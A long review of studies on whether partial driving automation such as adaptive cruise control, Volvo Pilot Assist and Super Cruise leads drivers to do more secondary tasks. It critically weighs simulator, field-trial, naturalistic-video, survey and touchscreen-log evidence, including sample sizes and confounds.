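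The figure of 261 percent averages nine studies whose results range from about 155 to 533 percent, with a median of 210 percent. The highest result comes from an experiment with only 10 people. Seven of the nine studies came from one group of researchers, who used the same task of comparing figures on a screen. The most important limitation is that the experimenters asked drivers to do these tasks whenever they had attention to spare. The average therefore measures how much drivers can do while the car steers, and is only weak evidence of how much they would choose to do.

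The review found two early road studies that disagree on whether drivers do secondary tasks more often when using adaptive cruise control (ACC). In a European field trial, researchers coded 416 driving events and found that drivers using ACC were about three times as likely to be busy with a secondary task as those driving manually. An American trial with 66 drivers found that they did secondary tasks 19 percent of the time, both with ACC and when driving manually.

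### Novice and experienced drivers

The Leeds experimenters recruited people who drove a great deal. In *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, He and Donmez (2019) examined whether new drivers respond differently. In a simulator with three screens and no motion, they tested 32 people driving manually and another 32 using Level 2 automation. Half of each group were novices who had been licensed for less than three years, and the other half had been licensed for at least eight.

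Half of the people in each group had a task on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel, so the findings on distraction come from 32 people, eight in each combination of experience and automation. They scrolled through ten three-word phrases to find the one that matched a target, much like searching for a song. They decided when to start the task and how fast to do it, although the experimenters promised a bonus of up to $8 that depended partly on the task. The rates below come from the statistical model that He and Donmez fitted to the data.

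| Taps on the screen per minute | Manual | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Novice drivers | 9 | 21 |
| Experienced drivers | 10 | 13 |

The novices' rate more than doubled with automation. The increase among experienced drivers was small enough to be chance, though with eight people in each cell the study could easily have missed a real increase. For the two groups combined, glances of more than 2 seconds at the screen were almost three times as frequent with automation, and the share of time spent looking at the screen was 14 percentage points higher. Experienced drivers looked at the screen more often than novices but for less time, and they made 62 percent fewer long glances.

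Age may explain some of this, since the novices were about 13 years younger on average. The experienced drivers in the automated group were about 6 years older than those in the manual group, which may have lowered their rate of tapping. He and Donmez ran the automated drives about four months after the manual ones, with different people, so they could not observe how any one driver's behavior changed with automation.

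The instructions in He and Donmez's experiment make its result more relevant to real Level 2 cars than the Leeds result, because the Leeds drivers had been promised a perfect system. He and Donmez explained the system's limits, told everyone to put safety first, and staged a practice drive in which the car ahead braked too hard for the adaptive cruise control to handle. Drivers with automation still made far more long glances than those without it.

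### What a simulator can and cannot show

Drivers in a simulator cannot get hurt, which probably changes their behavior more when the car steers itself than when they steer by hand. A driver who is steering watches the road partly for fear of a crash and partly because the car will soon leave its lane if he looks away. Even in a simulator, he has to keep the car in its lane. When the car steers itself, fear of a crash is the main reason to watch the road, and the simulator removes it. Simulators should therefore exaggerate how much automation adds to distraction. Jamson and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might not start a film so readily on a real and more dangerous road.

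The General Motors team found a similar effect. On the test track, which is safer than a highway, drivers spent 33 percent more time looking away when the car steered. In the team's simulator study of 63 people, drivers turned their heads away two to three times as often when the car steered as with ACC, according to de Winter and colleagues. The first result measures time and the second counts head turns, so they are not strictly comparable, but the effect looks considerably larger in the simulator.

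Simulators without motion also make manual driving harder than it is on the road, so automation brings more relief than it would in a real car. Carsten and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers doing certain secondary tasks strayed out of their lane much more often when the simulator's motion was off. This problem affects He and Donmez's study, but affects the Leeds studies much less.

The sessions were also short. In the studies that de Winter and colleagues pooled, total driving time averaged one hour and never exceeded three. This could bias the results in either direction. An owner who has used the system for a year may trust it more than a first-time user and look away more, or may have seen it fail and look away less.

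Finally, the experimenters supplied most of the tasks. Giving drivers a DVD implies that watching it is acceptable, whereas an experimenter in the passenger seat, as on the General Motors track, may discourage them from picking up a phone. The manual drives partly control for this, because the Leeds drivers had the same DVDs and hardly touched them. The experiments therefore give good reason to believe that automatic steering leads people to do more visual tasks, but they don't measure what share of an ordinary commute drivers would spend on their own phones, where they face real danger.

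Dunn and colleagues later analyzed two data sets from road studies and found the increase in visual-manual tasks in only one, where the odds were 80 percent higher with both systems on. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety trial reported by Automotive Fleet, drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with ACC than without it, contrary to the impression from Leeds that ACC alone changes little.

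## Volvo Pilot Assist: cruise control alone compared with added lane centering

In the Volvo S90, a driver can use ACC alone or with automatic steering, which Volvo calls Pilot Assist. Comparing the two modes in ordinary traffic, where drivers use their own phones and eat as they normally would, should show how the added steering affects what they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have published two such trials, but the second includes all ten drivers from the first.

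### The first ten drivers

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent an S90 to ten volunteers for four weeks each. They counted drivers as disengaged if the drivers were handling a phone or other electronics, including the car's own controls, or had both hands off the wheel, but did not count eating as disengagement.

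With adaptive cruise control alone, drivers were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often. With Pilot Assist, disengagement rose over the weeks, and drivers became significantly more likely than in manual driving to manipulate a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

The best-known numbers from this trial come from an IIHS press release, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). It originally reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. IIHS then found errors in the coding of the Volvo video. After recoding all of it, the researchers changed the first figure to "more than 3 times" and the second to "17 times".

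The correction notice describes both new figures as comparisons with the start of the study, which seems to be wrong for the second one. Reagan and colleagues analyzed the same ten drivers again in their 2024 paper. In the last two weeks, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.6 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The closest match to "more than 3 times" in the 2024 paper is a ratio of 3.28 for all visual-manual tasks, this time including eating and grooming. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.96 to 11.2, so it just includes 1, meaning no change.

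These ratios come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only 1.0 hour of the analyzed driving. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that hour, or just under 4 minutes, in about 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 7 episodes of phone manipulation. The confidence interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. These drivers took their hands off more often with Pilot Assist, but whether it was 5 times as often or 50 is unclear from these data.

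### Nineteen more drivers and two software updates

Reagan and colleagues went on to lend the cars to 19 more people whose driving they could analyze. While the trial was running, a Volvo dealer twice updated the software during routine maintenance, although the researchers had not asked for it. They therefore divided the drivers into three groups:

| | Group A (the first trial) | Group B | Group C |
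|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Period | Nov. 2016 – June 2017 | June 2017 – March 2018 | July 2018 – May 2019 |
| Automatic steering | Dropped out in some curves and tunnels | Nearly continuous | Nearly continuous |
| Reminder to steer | Original | Original | More urgent |
| Emphasis of the training | Limits of the system | Limits of the system | Benefits of the system |
| Analyzed driving | 35.6 hours | 28.9 hours | 74.3 hours |
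| Of this, with Pilot Assist | 2.6 hours | 3.0 hours | 25.9 hours |

The analysis covers only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads, meaning highways that cars enter and leave by ramps. The next table gives the share of this driving time that drivers spent on visual-manual tasks.

| | Manual | ACC alone | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| Group A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
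| Group B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| Group B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| Group C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| Group C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B did secondary tasks less with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but in the last two weeks they did them more. From the beginning, group C did secondary tasks for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice its share in manual driving, and this barely changed over the month.

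IIHS states in its press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, this is true only of group C. When the two halves of the month are weighted by hours driven, group A spent about 11 percent of its time with Pilot Assist on these tasks, compared with 14 percent of its time driving manually. The figures are 11 and 12 percent for group B, and 32 and 17 percent for group C. The statement is true of the last two weeks, but group A's difference in that period is small enough to be due to chance.

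The groups also differed in their secondary tasks. Group A handled phones more and took both hands off the wheel. Group B did almost no hands-off driving and never handled a phone with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, but the category covering eating, grooming and reaching for objects grew from 1.1 to 24.0 percent of its time with Pilot Assist. That increase comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and the episodes varied so much in length that a few long ones could account for most of it.

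Group C's secondary tasks mostly involved electronic devices, but drivers did very little typing. Phone manipulation took up less than 1 percent of their time with Pilot Assist. Across all driving modes, they spent 9.0 percent of the time holding a phone and 2.7 percent pressing buttons on the steering wheel, some of which may have been to adjust the cruise control. The coders recorded what drivers did with their hands but did not measure where they looked, so the IIHS finding that group C was distracted more than 30 percent of the time does not mean that drivers' eyes were off the road for that long. A driver holding a phone may be watching traffic, although he is poorly placed to grab the wheel.

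### Why the effect of the software is unknown

Comparing groups A and B comes closest to isolating the effect of an update, because the researchers recruited and trained both groups in the same way. The steering worked more continuously for group B, but its drivers did not use Pilot Assist significantly more, and they also became busier in the second half of the month. The share of time with both hands off the wheel was 6.2 percent in group A's last two weeks and zero in group B's. The update may have contributed to this difference, since Volvo told the researchers that the new software let drivers steer more themselves before the automatic steering became inactive. But with about three hours of Pilot Assist in each group, the habits of two or three drivers could explain the difference just as well.

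Groups B and C differed in both their reminders and their training. Group C had the more urgent reminder. Its training stressed the benefits of the automation, and the researcher first drove the car to demonstrate it. Groups A and B had learned mainly about the automation's limits, largely from Volvo's scripts, and had tried it when they felt ready. Drivers may well relax sooner after watching an expert relax while the car steers.

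The recruitment rule also changed. IIHS says it wanted only people who drove a lot on highways, and the new rule required at least 100 miles of highway driving a week. But the old rule required at least half an hour of highway driving each way on five days a week, which is about 300 miles at 60 mph, so the rule change does not explain why group C drove more than twice as much in the analyzed data. Press coverage of Massachusetts' move toward a ban on handheld phones, which the state enacted in 2019, may also have made drivers in groups B and C more careful with their phones.

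The more urgent reminder may still have shortened the time drivers kept both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, these episodes lasted 3.8 seconds on average in group C and 11.1 seconds in group A, which Volvo's representatives considered consistent with the purpose of the updates. Group C drivers were also the busiest with other tasks, which was possible because one hand on the wheel is usually enough to prevent the reminder. To measure the effect of the software itself, researchers would have to randomly assign the old and new versions to similar drivers in the same months.

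### What ACC does without the steering

Reagan and colleagues compared each mode with manual driving and with itself over time, but did not directly compare Pilot Assist with ACC. In the last two weeks, all three groups were busier when using Pilot Assist than when using ACC alone, by 9, 8 and 16 percentage points. These differences are the trial's best estimate of the effect of adding automatic steering, but they have no confidence intervals. In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less busy when using Pilot Assist than when using ACC.

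ACC had no consistent effect on how often drivers did visual-manual tasks compared with manual driving. Group A's odds of doing such a task were 27 percent lower with ACC in the first half of the month and 40 percent lower in the second. Group B's odds were twice as high with ACC in the second half. Group C's were 23 percent higher in the first half and about the same in the second.

Using ACC alone in a car that also has Pilot Assist may be a special case. According to IIHS, only 4 of the first 10 drivers still used ACC alone once they knew both systems, and they did so infrequently. A driver who chooses to steer when the car could do it may be cautious or on a difficult stretch of road, and in either case would probably not use a phone.

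The first trial originally included ten other volunteers, who drove a Range Rover Evoque that had ACC but no Pilot Assist. The increase in looking at and picking up phones reported by Automotive Fleet came from these drivers. The researchers removed their data when they corrected the paper, because the Evoque video had not gone through the same checks. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) then reported on ten drivers with ACC, probably the same people. From the first half of the month to the second, their odds of disengagement from driving rose more with ACC than in manual driving, but phone manipulation and hands-off driving increased only in manual driving.

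Older work also suggests that drivers have some attention to spare with ACC. Reagan and colleagues cite a test-track experiment by Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004), in which 18 experienced drivers followed another car while searching for items in a secondary task. Each drove once without ACC, once with ACC at a short following distance and once at a long one, in an order that varied between drivers. With ACC, they found more items per minute but responded more slowly in a hazard detection task and kept their position in the lane less steadily. The effect on both tasks was largest in people who scored high on a scale of sensation seeking. Like most of the experiments that de Winter and colleagues pooled, this one measured how much drivers can do with ACC when given a task.

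Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum (2016) compared levels of automation on real roads. According to Reagan and colleagues' summary, drivers with ACC experience did more secondary tasks when the car also steered. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, add that this increase occurred especially at lower speeds. The Volvo trial excluded driving below 25 mph, and therefore most stop-and-go traffic. In Stapel and colleagues' own Dutch data, drivers used partial automation most in slow highway traffic and above 80 km/h. The Volvo figures may therefore miss some of the conditions in which drivers do the most secondary tasks.

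### Free hands, growing trust or easier roads

The trial gives little support to the idea that automatic steering makes drivers busier simply by freeing their hands. In the last two weeks, group C had both hands off the wheel for 2.0 percent of its time with Pilot Assist and did visual-manual tasks for 33.7 percent. Even if the drivers were busy during every hands-off second, they did nearly all of these tasks with at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers in any car can steer with one hand and eat with the other. Group B kept a hand on the wheel throughout and still became much busier.

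The visual demand of steering is a more likely explanation. De Winter and colleagues cite research showing that a driver who steers must look at the road and correct the steering at least every 3 seconds. Unlike ACC, lane centering changes this requirement. The explanation also fits the Leeds result, in which drivers played far more video once the car steered. But the Volvo trial cannot confirm it, because the researchers did not measure glances.

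Growing trust would explain why groups A and B changed during the month. When people first use Pilot Assist, they may have to watch both the road and the system. *Performance of an Additional Task During Level 2 Automated Driving* describes a highway study in which 21 people drove with and without Pilot Assist. With the system on, they did worse on an added task and looked at the dashboard more than when they drove manually. The 9 who had used the system before did more of the task than the 12 who had not.

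This explanation could still fit group C, which was busy with secondary tasks from the start, if trust depends more on hours of use than on weeks of ownership. In the analyzed driving of the first two weeks, group C's members used Pilot Assist for an average of 2 hours each, compared with about 10 minutes for group A's and 14 for group B's. Group C's drivers could have gone through the same change in their first few trips, and a two-week average would hide it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the second trial, similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well led to distraction sooner. Plotting each driver's secondary tasks against hours of use would test this better than comparing calendar periods.

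Over the month, the odds of a visual-manual task also rose in manual driving, by 39 percent in group A and 53 percent in group C, so trust in automation doesn't explain all of the change. Drivers probably got used to the borrowed car and forgot about the cameras.

The average can also rise without any driver changing behavior. Suppose two people each use Pilot Assist for an hour in the first half of the month. One spends 2 percent of the hour on secondary tasks and the other 20 percent, so the average is 11 percent. If the more cautious driver then stops using the system, the average in the second half is 20 percent. This may have happened in the trial, because use of Pilot Assist fell from 1.6 hours to 1.0 in group A and from 2.4 to 0.6 in group B. Reagan and colleagues think that cautious drivers giving up the system after trying it probably widened the difference.

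Stapel and colleagues had a better baseline because they analyzed ten drivers who drove a Tesla or BMW manually for a month before spending two months using the automation as they liked. Drivers' side-to-side head movement did not change as they gained experience, and was about the same with automation as in the manual month. This is only weak evidence against growing distraction, since a driver can look down at a phone without turning their head. The researchers' method for classifying attention from head position was right only 69 percent of the time. Drivers also moved their heads less in the manual month than when they drove manually later on. Once people have automation, they may choose to drive manually when they need or want to look around more, so manual driving from that period is not a neutral baseline.

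Drivers may be using Pilot Assist on easy roads, where they would have picked up the phone anyway. Limiting the analysis to highways excludes town driving but does not account for how heavy the traffic was. The ACC results provide a rough check. Volvo's manual recommends both ACC and Pilot Assist for long highway trips in evenly flowing traffic, so if easy roads explained the whole increase, drivers should also have done more secondary tasks with ACC. Group C spent 18 to 19 percent of its time with ACC on secondary tasks, close to its share in manual driving, and 32 to 34 percent of its time with Pilot Assist. Easy roads are therefore unlikely to explain all of the increase, unless these drivers kept Pilot Assist for the easiest stretches.

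The effect of experience may also depend on how easy the road is. Reagan and colleagues cite research by McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers on the same routes before and after six weeks of practice. The drivers' workload with partial automation fell only on the less complex interstate.

### Nine people and a borrowed car

Group C accounts for 82 percent of the hours with Pilot Assist, so the strongest evidence in the second trial comes from nine people. One person can dominate the results in a group this small. One member of group C, who liked to steer with a leg, accounted for 87 percent of the group's time with both hands off the wheel while using ACC in the last two weeks. If one or two others habitually drove with a phone in hand, they could have raised the group's total phone use in the same way.

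The 2024 paper also reports 91 odds ratios. At the usual significance threshold, 4 or 5 of them would look like real effects even if automation and time made no difference. The increase in group C's visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist is significant in the first half of the month but not in the second, even though the shares are almost the same. The overall pattern therefore deserves more weight than any single comparison.

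All 29 drivers came from the Boston area and had at least some college education, and 22 of them had never driven a car with ACC. Lending them a camera-equipped car for four weeks can show how such people start to use the technology, but not what they would do after a year with their own car, once they had seen the system work several hundred times on the same commute or seen it fail.

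## Drivers recorded in everyday use: the Virginia Tech and Utah studies

Researchers need longer recordings than those from the Volvo trials to see what people do once automation has become a habit. Virginia Tech recorded people in their own cars for about a year, and a University of Utah team recorded commuters for six to eight weeks. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity partly funded by motor clubs, paid for both analyses. Virginia Tech reported that experienced users were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the automation on as with it off, while the Utah team saw no alarming increase.

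### Owners and borrowers in Virginia

Dunn and colleagues studied two groups of drivers around Washington, D.C. The owners were 30 of the 50 people who drove their own cars, chosen because software could reliably read the automation icons on their dashboards. They said at the start that they knew and trusted the systems. The borrowers were the 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks. Most had little or no experience with automation, and they received about an hour and a half of training.

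Owners had ACC and automatic steering on together for 12 percent of their driving time, or about 50 hours each. Borrowers had both on for 17 percent, or about 10 hours each. The table compares this driving with manual driving in which both systems were available but off.

| | Owners, manual | Owners, both systems on | Borrowers, manual | Borrowers, both systems on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with any secondary task | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |
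| Share of time with eyes off the road | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Share of time looking at something unrelated to driving | 4.4% | 10.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Average longest off-road glance | 0.94 s | 1.35 s | 1.40 s | 1.22 s |
| Share of off-road glances over 2 seconds | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |

All of the owners' differences are statistically significant. The shares of time can be compared between the two groups, but the share of clips with a task and the longest glance cannot, because the borrowers' clips lasted 15 seconds and the owners' lasted 10.

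In their project summary, Dunn and colleagues describe experienced users as "almost two times as likely" to drive distracted with the automation on. This figure seems to come from an odds ratio of 1.81 (95 percent confidence interval 1.20 to 2.74) for tasks that need the eyes, a hand or both. The share of clips showing such tasks did not nearly double. Tasks that need both the eyes and a hand, for example, rose by a third, from 24 to 32 percent of clips. With ACC alone, the owners did secondary tasks about as often as in matched manual driving.

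The borrowers did fewer secondary tasks with both systems on, mainly because they talked less. The odds of a purely mental task, such as chatting with a passenger or using a hands-free phone, were 1.5 times as high in manual driving. For tasks that need the eyes or hands, the difference was small enough to be chance. However, borrowers spent a smaller share of the time looking at things unrelated to driving when the automation was on.

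Crashes and near-crashes did not follow the same pattern as distraction. The owners averaged 0.23 of these events per 1,000 minutes with at least one system on and 0.20 with neither on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The borrowers were no more distracted with automation, but their event rate was twice as high with it (0.20 versus 0.10). They may have run into trouble while learning how the systems behaved. But their result comes from only 54 events, nearly all near-crashes, and the comparison does not account for differences in road type.

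### Does experience explain the difference?

Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers go through three phases. In the novelty phase, drivers test the automation and do not yet trust it. In the post-novelty phase, they understand how it works and may begin to rely on it too much. In the experienced phase, they use it routinely and may become inattentive because they have so little to do. On this account, the drivers who borrowed cars never left the novelty phase.

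The glance data fit this account only partly. Owners had their eyes off the road 3.5 percentage points more of the time than borrowers did with the automation on, but 5.1 points less in manual driving. Most of the contrast between the groups therefore comes from manual driving. Like Stapel and colleagues' drivers, the owners may have driven manually mainly when the road needed more attention. Matching clips by speed and time of day does not rule this out, since traffic can be light or dense at the same speed.

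Five of the owners had owned their cars for less than three months when they joined the study. Excluding them raised the odds ratio for tasks that need the eyes or hands from 1.8 to about 2. The phases would predict a rise, but this one is small, and the comparison does not track any driver from one phase to the next.

The groups also drove different cars. Several of the owners' cars had lane keeping assistance instead of lane centering, so they were not Level 2 cars. The 12 Teslas were known to have lane centering. Their drivers did secondary tasks about as often with the automation on as with it off, but a larger share of their glances at things unrelated to driving were long (9.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for the owners as a whole). With the planned eight pairs of clips per driver, the Tesla comparison has only about 96 pairs and could miss a moderate increase in secondary tasks.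 Even so, the well-known figure for experienced users comes from a mixture of cars, so it is weak evidence about lane centering in particular.

Klauer, Dunn and colleagues later used four data sets: one of drivers without Level 2 experience, two of experienced Level 2 drivers, and one of drivers whose cars had no automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off, which at least partly explains why they also spent a larger share of their time on them. Inexperienced drivers took longer than experienced ones over tasks on the instrument panel or the controls in the middle of the dashboard, but they may simply have had trouble finding the right menu.

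### The Utah commuters

Cooper and colleagues recruited 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation. Each borrowed a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac that met the full definition of Level 2, and practiced with it on the road for an hour. They commuted alone, and the researchers encouraged them to use the automation on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable, except on assigned manual days. Each week, coders analyzed a manual day and another day with similar weather.

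On the days when drivers could choose, they used the automation for 124 of the 161 hours coded, or 77 percent. Individual drivers ranged from 25 to 99 percent, and the average did not change significantly over the weeks. The Virginia drivers who borrowed cars had both systems on for only about a third of the time that speed and lane markings allowed. The encouragement probably explains part of this difference. Stapel and colleagues found a rate of 57 to 63 percent on highways among Dutch drivers who used automation as they liked.

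The cars gave more warnings as the weeks passed. Among drivers who received any, the rate varied from about one every half hour to almost two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance to silence with a light push on the wheel. Cooper and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that drivers became more relaxed about monitoring the automation. But 29 of the 30 drivers had cars that warned them when they put too little force on the steering wheel, and only the Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. The warnings therefore show that drivers held the wheel more loosely or let go of it, which they could do while watching the road.

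The coders' results for secondary tasks depend on which manual driving serves as the comparison:

| Task | Automation compared with manual driving by choice | Automation compared with assigned manual days | Change over the weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to the radio | More | More | No clear change |
| Text messaging | More | No clear difference | Increased |
| Phone conversation | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear change |
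| Navigation | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear change |
| Video | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear change |
| All tasks added together | More | No clear difference | Increased |

Drivers texted very little in the first week, then much more from the second week on, at a roughly constant rate. Texting increased both in manual driving and with the automation on. In its summary of the project, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) suggests that drivers may have grown more comfortable multitasking in these cars. They may also have got used to the cameras, as the Volvo drivers probably did. The results for the later weeks are less certain because coders had video from 30 drivers in the third week but only 12 in the eighth.

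*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports the video results alongside attention tests and surveys of the same people. In road tests before the weeks of commuting, drivers seemed to pay more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually. After those weeks, their attention with the automation on had declined on the simpler highway, though recordings of brain activity showed no such decline.

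In the surveys, the drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on and became more comfortable letting their minds wander. The video does not clearly show that they did more of these things than on the days when they were assigned to drive manually. The drivers may have been comparing automated driving with the times they chose to drive manually, often in worse traffic. They may also have been thinking of things that the coders did not count as secondary tasks, such as looking at the scenery.

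### Where the two studies agree

The Virginia Tech researchers assigned no manual days, so they could compare automation only with manual driving that people had chosen. When Cooper and colleagues made the same comparison in the Utah data, they also found more texting and more secondary tasks in total with the automation on. The results conflict only when the Utah comparison uses the assigned manual days, on which drivers did more secondary tasks than when they chose to drive manually.

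This suggests that part of the increase among the owners comes from their choice of when to drive manually. A made-up example shows how large this part could be. Suppose commuters text for 10 percent of the time with the automation on and 6 percent when they choose to drive manually. If they use the automation for 77 percent of the commute, they text for 9.1 percent of the commute. Suppose also that they text for 8.5 percent of the commute on days when they are assigned to drive manually. The usual comparison, between automated driving and chosen manual driving, would show an increase of 4 percentage points, but having the automation would add only 0.6 points to texting over the whole commute.

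This explanation fits the borrowers less well, because they also chose when to drive manually and yet did fewer secondary tasks with the automation on. Perhaps they had not yet learned which situations suited the automation, so their manual driving included more easy stretches. Their clips were also unmatched, so the two kinds of driving may have been recorded on different roads, with more of the manual driving in business districts.

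Automation may still affect texting despite the Utah result. On the days they were assigned to drive manually, drivers texted somewhat less on average than with the automation on, but more than when they chose to drive manually. With 30 people, the study could miss a real increase of moderate size. The total for all tasks is not very informative, because it counts listening to the radio as much as texting and adds up tasks that overlap.

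Cooper and colleagues also did not measure glances, and the owners' glances changed more than the number of their tasks did. If a driver texts just as often with automation but looks down for twice as long each time, counting texts would not reveal the change. Cooper and colleagues cite Gaspar and Carney (2019) for the danger of diverting eyes and thought from monitoring the automation. A study that combined assigned manual days with eye tracking would test this danger much better than either the Virginia or the Utah study.

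The drivers' amount of practice could also matter. If the coded days were typical, each Utah commuter used the automation for roughly 16 hours in total, compared with 10 hours for the borrowers and 50 for the owners, not counting any earlier experience the owners had. Overreliance might take longer to develop than the Utah study lasted. But if growing trust in the automation were the main cause, secondary tasks should have increased faster with the automation than without it during those weeks, and they did not clearly do so.

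### What regular users admit

Researchers can survey many more experienced drivers than they can film. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 owners for IIHS in 2021 and reported the results in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023). About a third used General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on some roads. The others used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot, both of which required hands on the wheel. The table gives the percentage who said they did each activity at least sometimes, first with the system on and then with it off.

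| | Super Cruise (on / off) | ProPILOT Assist (on / off) | Autopilot (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 44 / 18 |
| Using phone apps | 21 / 5 | 16 / 9 | 39 / 13 |
| Watching videos | 5 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 20 / 8 |
| Eating | 65 / 30 | 43 / 34 | 46 / 31 |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54 / 12 | 22 / 10 | 44 / 19 |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44 / 5 | 15 / 8 | 40 / 14 |

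The drivers' beliefs about safety changed even more. Sixty percent of Super Cruise users thought texting was safe with the system on, compared with 2 percent with it off. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable letting the car drive while they weren't watching the road.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that permission to drive hands-free makes drivers more willing to do visual-manual tasks. The large increases among Super Cruise users fit this, but Autopilot users, who were instructed to keep their hands on the wheel, also reported large increases. Super Cruise users were also older, with 61 percent aged 55 or older, compared with 31 percent of Autopilot users. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of the system from the effect of differences between the people who buy it.

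How the researchers surveyed people may also have affected the answers. They interviewed 90 percent of the Super Cruise users by phone, while two thirds of the Autopilot users answered online, where it may be easier to admit to watching a film at the wheel. Some online answers may have been careless. Six percent of Autopilot users said that they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off, which is hard to believe.

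A survey like this measures how many people do a task rather than how long they spend on it. A driver who texts once a month and one who texts on every trip could both answer "sometimes". If automation leads many people to text occasionally, the survey would show a large change, but a few hundred hours of video might show hardly any. The survey therefore contradicts the Utah video less strongly than the percentages suggest. It is better evidence that many regular users consider these tasks acceptable with automation on than it is of how long they spend on them.

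Many users said they had been doing something else when the car reminded them to pay attention. Of these, about a third of the ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot users said they did such things less often afterwards, compared with 7 percent of the Super Cruise users. Nearly half of Autopilot users and about a quarter of the others had at some point needed to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected. Between 9 and 16 percent of those drivers, depending on the system, said they had been doing something that took their eyes off the road the last time this happened.

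### Drivers who switch it on in order to text

Automation may encourage a driver to pick up a phone, or a driver who wants to use the phone may switch on the automation first. Mueller and colleagues, citing Noble and colleagues (2021) among others, report that as drivers get used to automation, they often use it to help them do other things. If a driver would have sent a message anyway, sending it with the automation on may even be safer, as Dunn and colleagues point out. Automation adds to the danger if it leads drivers to send messages they would otherwise have left until they parked, or to look away from the road for longer.

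Because of their instructions, the Utah drivers had the automation on for most of the commute, so they were less likely to have switched it on because they were about to text. The Virginia owners used it for only 12 percent of their driving, so it is more plausible that they saved it for moments when they wanted to do something else.

In a current project, Virginia Tech researchers plan to check whether drivers turn on partial automation when they are about to do a distracting task or are becoming drowsy. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes the project, which involves more than 230 drivers of Level 2 cars, each recorded for up to 18 months. The cars are newer than those in most earlier studies, which matters because carmakers have since refined both the automation and the driver monitoring.

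## Touchscreen logs from production cars: when drivers start and stop a task

A driver who waits for an empty stretch of road to answer a message takes less risk than one who answers it at a busy junction. Studying this timing requires thousands of examples of similar tasks on different roads, more than people can easily find by reviewing video. Carmakers can collect these examples automatically because a car's center-screen software can log every touch. Ebel and colleagues combined such logs with eye tracking and driving data from Mercedes-Benz cars to see how drivers change their use of the screen when the car takes over part of the driving.

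### Whether, when and how

Self-regulation is a driver's own adjustment of when to start, pause and stop a secondary task. Ebel and colleagues use a scheme from the traffic psychologist Christina Rudin-Brown, which divides it into three levels:

- **Strategic:** whether to do the task on this trip at all. Some drivers say they never do secondary tasks in heavy traffic, in bad weather or at night. In a simulator study of phone use, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Mate! I'm running 10 min late*, treated pulling over to use the phone as a strategic decision.
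- **Tactical:** when to begin. A driver who wants to change the destination may wait a few seconds until the car is past the roadworks.
- **Operational:** how to interleave the task with watching the road. A driver typing an address may look up after every two letters instead of every five because the car ahead is slowing.

Ebel and colleagues review studies of manual driving, which have mixed results on how well drivers time secondary tasks to suit the demands of driving. Several found that drivers were less likely to start a visual-manual phone task at high speed or in sharp turns. Liang and colleagues found that drivers avoided starting a task just before the driving became harder, but did not put it off when the driving was already hard. In an experiment by Horrey and Lesch, drivers knew very well which situations were demanding, but this had little influence on when they did the task.

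### The Mercedes-Benz logs

More than 100 cars from Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet sent data between mid-October 2021 and mid-January 2022. Employees used the cars for testing, transfers and leisure trips. Nobody gave the drivers a task, so Ebel and colleagues inferred the tasks from touches on the screen. They grouped touches into one sequence until the driver went more than 10 seconds without touching the screen.

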